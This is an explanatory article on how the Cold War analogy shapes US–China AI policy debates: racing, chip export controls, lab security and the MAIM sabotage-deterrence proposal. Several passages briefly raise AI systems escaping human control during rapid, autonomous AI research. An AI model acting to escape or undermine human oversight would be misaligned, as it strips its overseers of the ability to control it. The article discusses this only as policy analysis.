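# The Cold War analogy for US–China competition over AI

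## What is the Cold War analogy, and how did it come to be applied to AI?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1947 to 1991. In debates about AI, the Cold War analogy means using that rivalry to reason about the current competition between the United States and China. American officials, heads of AI companies and policy analysts use it, some to argue that the United States must move faster and others to suggest how two nuclear powers might control a dangerous technology.

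People who draw the comparison have some or all of six features of the Cold War in mind. Two blocs of allies, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, faced each other. They held opposed ideologies, and each offered its own as a model to the rest of the world. Their arms race had given the two superpowers more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them by the mid-1980s. Western states denied the Soviet bloc advanced technology, coordinating their export limits from 1949 through a committee called CoCom. Nuclear deterrence discouraged a direct attack, because from the 1960s either superpower could have destroyed the other even after absorbing a first strike. The two eventually negotiated restraint, starting with a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963 and then signing missile treaties from 1972.

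The two sides showed restraint only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had brought them close to nuclear war, so the lessons writers draw from the Cold War depend on which part of it they have in mind. Those thinking of 1957 ask for money and engineers, while those thinking of 1972 ask for talks. The word "race" is also ambiguous. The race to the Moon had a finish line, which the United States crossed in July 1969, but the nuclear arms race had none, since each new lead lasted only until the other side caught up. People who talk of "winning" AI tend to assume that it has a finish line, as the Moon race did, and that the stakes are as high as in the arms race.

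*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 WIRED article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer, which ran in print as *Divided We Fail*. Thompson and Bremmer warned against such a war. They wrote that talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI had already spread through the American media by the middle of that year.

### AGI, superintelligence and the security dilemma

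Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it would perhaps be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. These ideas matter to international politics because AI can help to build better AI. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, a country that reached AGI slightly ahead of its rival might reach superintelligence well ahead of it. Some writers think this would bring a decisive advantage, one large enough to overcome the rival's military, including its nuclear deterrent. Others doubt that progress would be so fast, or that any lead would be so useful.

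In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less secure, so both arm even if neither wants a conflict. Ryan Hass and Zach Balin, in the Brookings Institution's *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, thought the United States and China were already in an acute security dilemma and that AI could deepen it. As militaries build AI into weapons, each government has a reason to take control of research and disclose less about it, which gives the other a reason to assume the worst.

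### Sputnik and the two "Sputnik moments" of AI

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The 84-kilogram metal sphere did little except transmit a radio signal. The rocket that launched it mattered more, because it could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. The United States responded within a year. The Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which later paid for much of the early work on computer networks and on AI. Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put roughly a billion dollars over four years into student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

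A 2019 article in The Intercept opposing the use of "Sputnik moment" for AI pointed out that the satellite did not really surprise the people in power. Washington had announced its own satellite project in 1955. NASA grew out of an aeronautics agency that dated from 1915, and supporters of federal aid to education had been bringing bills to Congress for years. Sputnik got stalled proposals through in months. The original Sputnik moment was therefore a public shock that won money and votes for people who already had plans, and it seems fair to hold later "Sputnik moments" to that standard and no higher one.

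According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, the shock of Sputnik was effective because it showed at once that rocketry was a critical technology and that the United States was behind in it. The article argues that China's equivalent was AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, to play the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. More than 280 million people, most of them Chinese, watched the 2016 match, according to Hass and Balin. They quote Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, who said that it "lit a fire under the Chinese technology community".

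Writers disagree about which match was the turning point. The Council on Foreign Relations article names the 2016 match. In an extract from his book, Lee calls Ke Jie's defeat in 2017 China's Sputnik moment, and Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, writes that "the world changed" on 25 May 2017.

AlphaGo's victories probably raised the priority of AI in Chinese policy, but they did not start that policy. China's cabinet had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. In July 2017 the government issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which pledged national resources and set a timetable: China was to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major advances of its own by 2025 and lead the world in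 AI by 2030. That plan appeared within two months of Ke Jie's defeat, which is too soon for a government to have conceived and drafted it in response, so the 2016 match is more likely to have influenced it.

The little evidence from the private sector fits this. WIRED quotes a venture investor who had been quietly putting money into Chinese AI companies before the match and began advertising the strategy after seeing how much attention it drew: "So we went big." Something similar happened in Washington in 1957 and 1958, and AlphaGo could reasonably be called a Sputnik moment under the modest definition above.

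DeepSeek has a weaker claim to being a Sputnik moment. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed on par with some of the leading American ones. Six days later Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. However, R1 met only part of the Council on Foreign Relations test. It suggested that the American lead was smaller and cheaper to erase than many investors had assumed, but it did not put the United States behind, and Americans already knew that AI was a critical technology.

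The dates also fit the Sputnik comparison poorly. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January. President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan on 23 January. Both came before Andreessen's remark and the fall in the markets. The response afterwards was mainly talk. He and Heeks record that Washington called DeepSeek "a wake-up call", that technology executives vowed in congressional hearings that America must win, and that officials blamed gaps in chip export controls. Congress passed nothing like the education act of 1958. DeepSeek probably strengthened an existing consensus, which is a smaller effect than the phrase "Sputnik moment" implies.

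### From commission reports to presidential posts

The Cold War analogy reached the US government partly through Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Horowitz's 2018 paper *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power* reported Schmidt's view that the United States needed a national AI strategy, as it had needed one for space technology during the Cold War. Schmidt then chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up with 15 technologists, executives and security officials as members. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021.

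The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was wary of the analogy in its *Final Report*. It wrote at the start of the executive summary that "no comfortable historical reference captures the impact" of AI on national security, and that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". But it also asked for much of what the Cold War had produced. It wanted a "National Defense Education Act II", export controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies, and a lead of at least two generations over China in advanced chips. In the report's covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council and likened it to the National Security Council that Washington built after the Second World War. They declared that "we must win the AI competition" that was sharpening the rivalry with China, and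 also called it "a values competition".

The commissioners also recommended restraint. They wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and to find places to discuss with its competitors how AI might destabilise a crisis. They did not want a full break with China and, as Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*, thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

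Three and a half years later another congressional body dropped most of these reservations. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has advised Congress on the security side of trade with China since 2000. In November 2024 its 12 members voted unanimously for a report with 32 recommendations. The first, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government project of this kind in a widely read essay that June.)

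The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition is much closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the ordinary sense, so the commission was proposing a race to a more distant and more dangerous goal than the term "AGI" implies. Its reference to the Manhattan Project is also odd, because that secret wartime programme to build the first atomic bombs began in 1942, before the Cold War. The concrete measures were more modest: multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies.

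The AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned the comparison into presidential policy. The White House titled it *Winning the Race*, and the officials who signed its introduction wrote that the United States and its allies must win "just like we won the space race", a parallel that Schmidt's commission had rejected. The plan combined lighter regulation and faster data centre construction at home with exports of American AI to allies and tighter enforcement of chip controls against China. The exports can be read as bloc-building, and the chip controls as technology denial.

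By autumn 2026 Trump was making the argument with little reference to history. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump told reporters the next day that "whoever wins with AI wins" (*While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). He also argued that winning would itself help with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He then repeated the slogan in capitals in a social media post and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown (*Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, 2026). Vladimir Putin had made much the same claim years earlier, when he predicted that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world".

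On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force", likening it to the Space Force of his first term. Diplomacy was also under way, as the US treasury secretary was to meet China's premier the following day, with AI expected on the agenda (Earle, 2026, *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’*). On 4 October Trump announced the body's creation as the "Super Intelligence Force", to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*).

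An American official who now speaks of leading in "super intelligence" may mean no more than leading in AI. On 29 September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress to consider (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

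### How people justify the frame

The fullest study of the "AI cold war" as a narrative is by He and Heeks. They searched two academic databases for the phrase, kept 62 publications that appeared by 2024 and dealt with US–China relations, and read them alongside documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. They found that those who accept the frame mostly base it on securitisation, the term in international relations for presenting an issue as a threat to national security grave enough to justify exceptional measures.

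The analogy has reasonable grounds. Most advances in AI have both civilian and military uses, and AI software spreads through the whole economy and is harder to contain within borders than missiles are. Governments and defence contractors are spending heavily on military AI, and China's armed forces have adopted "intelligentized warfare" as a goal. Because AI is also used for surveillance, some writers see it as a weapon in a contest between democracy and autocracy. Beijing officially rejects talk of a new cold war, but He and Heeks think its frequent complaints about America's "cold war mentality" have probably helped to popularise the idea.

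Critics of the analogy make three main charges. They think it exaggerates China's capabilities, much as American officials overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s. They suspect that it suits technology companies, which can cite China when they oppose regulation or ask for public money. They also fear its effects on scientific cooperation, on third countries under pressure to choose a side, and on China's military planning.

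The review describes these arguments well but does not settle them. A search for the phrase "AI cold war" tends to find people who have a view on the phrase, while a document such as the 2021 commission report can draw heavily on the Cold War and still reject the comparison. The accusation about motives is also weaker than it may seem, because a company can profit from a real threat.

### Three uses of the analogy

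People use the Cold War analogy for at least three purposes, and each needs its own evidence. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating the analogy as one claim.

Some writers use the analogy to describe the US–China rivalry. Its accuracy depends on alliances, trade, ideology and Chinese capabilities, and even hawkish writers do not claim a close match. Herman argues that the Soviets never had the scientific, technological or economic means to remake the world, and that China does. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center quotes Schmidt's view that the Soviet Union might have won the Cold War with modern data analytics. If Herman and Schmidt are right, the Cold War's outcome is poor evidence for how this contest will end.

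Others use the analogy as a reason to race. For this, the analogy must describe the competition well, but it must also be true that there is a finishing line, that crossing it first brings a decisive advantage, that China is running for the same line, and that haste will not cause a disaster of its own. The proposal for a new Manhattan Project relies on all four assumptions. The Soviet example supports none of them, since for most of the Cold War neither side could gain a decisive advantage by finishing first.

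The analogy can also be used to draw safety lessons, which depend less on how alike the two rivalries are than on whether a particular measure would work on a particular technology. A hotline requires only that both governments want to avoid an accidental war, but a treaty that caps numbers requires something inspectors can count, and Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Someone could therefore reject both the Cold War as a description of US–China relations and the race itself, and still support a hotline.

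## What is the hawkish case built on the analogy, and does it hold?

The fullest argument for racing is *Situational Awareness*, the essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. Superintelligence, he argues, would put billions of automated scientists and engineers to work and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, stealth and guided weapons, routed it in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. If military research ran ten times as fast as it used to, a country could gain a lead of that size in two or three years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one year, or perhaps a few months, might be enough.

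He also thinks the advantage would extend to nuclear forces. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones would disable missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched.

Aschenbrenner expected China to compete seriously once its leaders grasped all this. Chinese factories could already make "7-nanometre" chips, which are behind the leading edge but of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that China paid only two to three times as much for the same performance. He expected the largest data centres to need 100 gigawatts, and China had added roughly as much electricity-generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thought China could steal any technology it failed to invent. If the Communist Party built superintelligence first, he argued, it could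 make its rule permanent, because robot police and soldiers built to obey would never stage a coup.

The rest of the argument is about safety. Aschenbrenner accepts that AI systems that design their own successors might escape human control, and that the leading country may need to pause for six months to check them. He argues that a country could do this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month lead. He dismisses a treaty in the meantime because countries would be too tempted to race ahead in secret. He therefore thinks the United States should win first and then offer China a deal. The United States would leave the Chinese government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI.

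### Would a lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is poor evidence about war with a nuclear-armed country. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues against this premise in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first beating the enemy's army. This is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion despite having 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy.

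To remove that protection, an attacker would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to get thousands of steps right on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. A defence would have to stop bombs delivered by hypersonic missile, by undersea drone or among smuggled drugs. The weaker side could also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, hide warheads on the seabed, or keep its missile submarines in a lake that enemy submarine-hunters cannot reach.

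The best reply is in AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. The leading country might then build the means for a disarming strike faster than its rival could build countermeasures. Fearon's argument does depend on the weaker side having time to respond, and he admits that a sudden, one-sided advantage in hacking could matter in the short run.

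But the attacker's leaders would still have to believe the strike would work. Two analysts whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed think that near-certainty of success would remain extremely hard to achieve even with AI, and that a 95 per cent effective first strike would still be a huge gamble. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so destroying 95 per cent of them would leave about 30.

The early Cold War is a closer comparison than Iraq. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and the United States responded with an airlift. It had only about 50 bombs then, so a lead in superintelligence might well be worth more. Still, the United States could not dictate terms during its four years as the only nuclear power. Aschenbrenner writes that a war against a country without superintelligence "would simply be no contest". It seems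 more likely that a large lead would frighten nuclear rivals, which is itself dangerous, long before it allowed anyone to disarm them.

Aschenbrenner's other forecasts have held up better. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected to the prediction of AGI by 2027 on the grounds that language models could not reason. He pointed to their failures at arithmetic with five-digit numbers and to abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. Models have since improved enough to make this evidence outdated, and the prediction looks much less extravagant than it did. China has also turned out to be a competitor, although DeepSeek, a private company, produced R1 without the national mobilisation that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

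### Does a lead buy safety?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant many of the hawks' assumptions and still conclude that racing is against the racer's own interest. They model the choice of whether to race as a game between two countries and score each outcome, using the scores only to rank the outcomes.

| What the two countries do | As hawks see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage |
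|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

By the hawks' scores, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for racing when both countries race, because haste raises the risk of losing control of AI, of nuclear war and of several other catastrophes. If development goes twice as fast, for example, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. They also lower the score for racing alone, because a decisive advantage may require a very large lead, and rivals can close that lead by theft or prevent it by sabotage. They conclude that, with these changes, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

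This result is weaker than it sounds, because although a country gains nothing on the final scores by racing if its rival holds back, it does better to race if its rival races, scoring 1 instead of 0. The case against racing therefore depends on whether each country can affect what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it can, because a country that races persuades its rival that holding back is hopeless, so believing in a race could help cause one. Critics make the same complaint about Aschenbrenner's essay, and Kannegieter warned that leaders who believed in an existential contest could justify almost anything to win it. This is a reasonable worry about any forecast that also calls for action, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

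A more practical weakness of Aschenbrenner's plan is that a two-year lead makes nobody safer unless the leader is willing to slow down and give up some of it. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, Trump replied that China would gain most. A president could make that argument however large the lead was, so a government that accepts it will never pause.

The idea of winning first and negotiating afterwards also has little support. Aschenbrenner says the United States took this path with nuclear weapons. But in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation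 Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The United States and China have also started discussing AI before either has won. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### The company leaders' version

The heads of the leading AI companies have made a milder form of the argument. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and scale up AI quickly. The coalition would then have leverage from "robust military superiority", as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes him, and from an offer to share the benefits of AI with a widening circle of countries, in the hope that even adversaries would eventually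 prefer to join.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world faced a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI. He called for an American-led coalition, better security at AI laboratories, more data centres and continued dialogue with China.

These proposals resemble the building of the Western alliance in the late 1940s more than the Manhattan Project. They are easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's argument because they can work without a disarming strike: a bloc that is richer and better armed than its rival has influence even if deterrence holds. However, Amodei has also relied on the stronger premise. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote his remark that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI helps to build better AI.

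The two men have since used the argument differently. In 2026 Amodei called for using the lead to slow down and work on safety, as Aschenbrenner intended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2025 Altman's company cited the race with China when it opposed copyright rules that would limit its training data. A country could adopt such rules and still be a democracy with excellent AI, so the Cold War framing adds little to the copyright dispute.

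### Securing the laboratories

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. A congressional committee concluded in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months, and historians usually estimate one to two years. Spying didn't save more time because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

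A thief who copied an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would have the finished product, as if Fuchs had stolen the bomb itself. But the thief would still need chips to run it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote for the Perry World House volume, expects computing power to be the main limit on countries that steal American models. Stolen weights also go out of date once the victim trains a better model, so they would ordinarily save the thief about as much time as it was already behind, which might be less than Fuchs saved Stalin.

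The exception is the theft Aschenbrenner fears most, that of a model that can do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to build the next model. He also worries about the theft of algorithms. He writes that someone could explain the key ideas in an hour's phone call, and that they might be worth as much as having a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger.

AI companies are poorly prepared for an attack by a leading state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put them at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would withstand a priority operation by such a state. Tighter security would probably lengthen a lead but not guarantee one. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from the Soviet case that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory guarded like Los Alamos.

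Securing the labs is still the soundest of the hawkish policies, because the case for it doesn't depend on a decisive advantage or even on a race. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a criminal group to get hold of a dangerous model. Brundage thinks the two governments may even want each other's labs to be secure, just as each wants the other to have firm control of its nuclear weapons.

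### Chip controls and CoCom

CoCom, the West's export-control committee, met in Paris and had no founding treaty. Its members, eventually most of NATO plus Japan and Australia, kept common lists of controlled weapons, nuclear items and civilian technology with military uses. Any member could veto an exception to these controls.

Each government enforced the lists itself, and some did it badly. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied a Soviet shipyard with computer-controlled equipment for milling submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, and in 1987 members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Technology denial also strained the alliance in other ways. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed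 equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to go ahead, and the administration backed down within five months.

The current controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the machinery, adopted their own limits in 2023, and the three countries' controls together are the closest current equivalent to CoCom.

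Since then American policy has gone back and forth. The Biden administration's last major rule, summarised in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said four months later that it would rescind the rule, but warned companies that using some of Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law (STR Trade's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). In November 2025, during a trade truce with Beijing, the administration began a one-year suspension of a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies. A month later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

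Policy then changed direction again. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need licences wherever they operate. On 16 November it issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips in data centres abroad. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence.

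Chinese companies can train models on American chips in other countries. CoCom never had to deal with this kind of remote access, because Soviet engineers could not rent a Japanese milling machine and use it remotely. Brundage cites a 2025 newspaper report of Chinese companies flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to train models on American chips there.

The November rule also resembles the pipeline dispute more than CoCom's agreed lists, because Washington alone decided which friendly countries to restrict. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed it as protection for America's lead in the AI race.

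CoCom's record suggests that controls can delay a rival but rarely stop one. Soviet computing fell years behind, although central planning may have contributed more to this than CoCom did. Delay appeals to hawks who care about safety because it lengthens the American lead without requiring American companies to cut corners. But Washington's actions since 2022 cast doubt on how far it believes the rest of the argument. It relaxed its chip rules during a trade truce, which it would hardly have done if it were convinced that these chips could produce a decisive weapon.

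### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Eric Schmidt, whose commission had declared in 2021 that America must win, co-wrote a very different proposal in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because it would fear domination if the rival succeeded and disaster if the rival lost control. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

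Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* describes how such a conflict might escalate. A state would first spy on its rival's projects, then covertly interfere with training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and in an extreme case fire missiles at data centres.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, but MAIM has a state threaten to strike before a rival's project succeeds, rather than retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage deters even if the saboteur can't be identified, and that MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

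Critics doubt that states could observe rivals' AI progress well enough to deter it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that satellites can count missile silos, but progress in AI is mostly invisible from outside. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American projects closely because those projects have weak security. But it notes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and a government that does not believe in the danger will not threaten anyone over it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM gives states a reason to accept inspections.

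The proposal's red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people. David Abecassis objects that this process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, it would take months or years. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line, since American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas AI takes over research gradually. A rival would have to judge from incomplete, stolen information when AI had gone from assisting researchers to working on its own.

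Escalation is the most serious problem. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They also doubt that it would deter, because a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the real aggression, and think that even a country determined to race would have to move money from research to protecting its data centres.

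That protection could make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became hard to hack, governments could threaten them only with missiles, and a government acting on bad intelligence might fire at another nuclear power. They cannot say whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

The hawkish policies also conflict with each other. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lock down its laboratories as fast as it can, while Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage so drastically that rivals see it as an escalation. Many defences keep out both spies and saboteurs, and a rival watching them go up could not easily tell which the company had in mind, even if a company could in principle guard its weights against theft and leave its data centres exposed to attack.

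## Does the comparison fit the facts, and could it make itself true?

The US–China rivalry resembles the Cold War most closely militarily. The two differ greatly in trade, in who builds the technology and in how other countries align. These differences matter more for some uses of the analogy than for others.

Trade is the easiest part of the comparison to measure. In 1979, a good year for East–West trade, the United States and the Soviet Union traded about $4.5 billion of goods, roughly $20 billion in today's money. That was about 1 per cent of American goods trade, and most of it was farm produce. In 2025 the United States and China traded about $415 billion of goods, or 7 per cent, even though tariffs had cut the figure from about $580 billion the year before.

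This weakens the case for copying CoCom. The West could deny the Soviet bloc technology with little harm to itself, whereas China can retaliate. After Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earth minerals in October 2025, the two governments agreed within weeks to suspend their newest restrictions. The first Cold War stayed cold, but trade between the US and China makes that less reassuring. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *To Win the "New Cold War" Forget the "First Cold War"* cites the political scientist Dale Copeland, who found that rivals who depend on trade with each other become more likely to fight when they expect to lose it. Japan's reaction to the American oil embargo of 1941 is the standard example. Washington and Moscow traded so little that they never faced this danger, and any new trade deal could only improve relations.

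China is also a larger rival than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet economy barely reached half the size of America's, while China's was about three quarters as large in 2021 and is now closer to two thirds. One Chinese shipyard launches more tonnage in a year than all American yards combined. The United States cannot count on outspending and outbuilding China over decades, as it could expect to do with the Soviet Union.

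Governments commissioned the bombs, missiles and Moon rockets of the Cold War, whereas companies are building AI, mostly to sell it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which is about twice the cost of the Apollo programme in today's money. A new Manhattan Project would probably add only secrecy and state control to this effort.

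James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects to the phrase "arms race" because AI is a software tool and not a weapon. In earlier arms races, governments could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead. AI can be measured in so many ways that choosing the right measures can support almost any claim about who is ahead. Lewis goes too far in calling AI "not easily made lethal", since armed forces already use it to choose targets and some models can break into computer networks. But his point about counting is sound, and it means that a finish line is hard to define and treaties that cap numbers of weapons are hard to copy.

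The ideological contest is milder too. The Soviet Union supported communist parties and revolutions around the world. China sells surveillance equipment and promotes its own style of government, but it doesn't ask its customers to become communist. Its only formal treaty ally is North Korea. Many Asian countries rely on the United States for security and on China for trade, and they can keep doing both as long as the contest is mainly economic. That complicates proposals such as Amodei's coalition of democracies, which would need these countries to choose.

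### The military likeness

People who defend the comparison recognize that China differs from the Soviet Union. Robert Kaplan of the Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the military contest with China "nothing less than a new cold war" and says China is a stronger opponent than the Soviet Union was. Hal Brands and the historian John Lewis Gaddis accept that the two countries are very different, but argue that cold wars are a recurring kind of great-power rivalry and that the US–China rivalry is another one.

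People who compare the US–China rivalry to the Cold War have a good case. The two countries plan for war with each other, both have nuclear weapons, and China is expanding its arsenal quickly. Taiwan is somewhat like West Berlin, a small, exposed place that two nuclear powers might fight over. It also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

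The military similarities between the Cold War and US–China competition support the case for hotlines, but they do little to support the argument that the United States must reach superintelligence first, because two countries can be military rivals without racing toward the same technological goal.

### How far behind is China?

In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Americans were overestimating China's AI. They judged Chinese language models to be years behind the best American ones. Chinese laboratories relied heavily on research and code published abroad, were losing access to the best chips, and had to satisfy the censors. The three therefore rejected the claim that regulating American AI would give China the lead.

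Their estimate of the gap is out of date. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by much more than a year. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites another measure, from Stanford University's AI Index, on which the difference in performance fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also puts the lag at "just months", with Chinese companies spending a fraction as much as American ones. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind. These comparisons cover only released models, so the gap between the best systems inside the laboratories could be larger or smaller.

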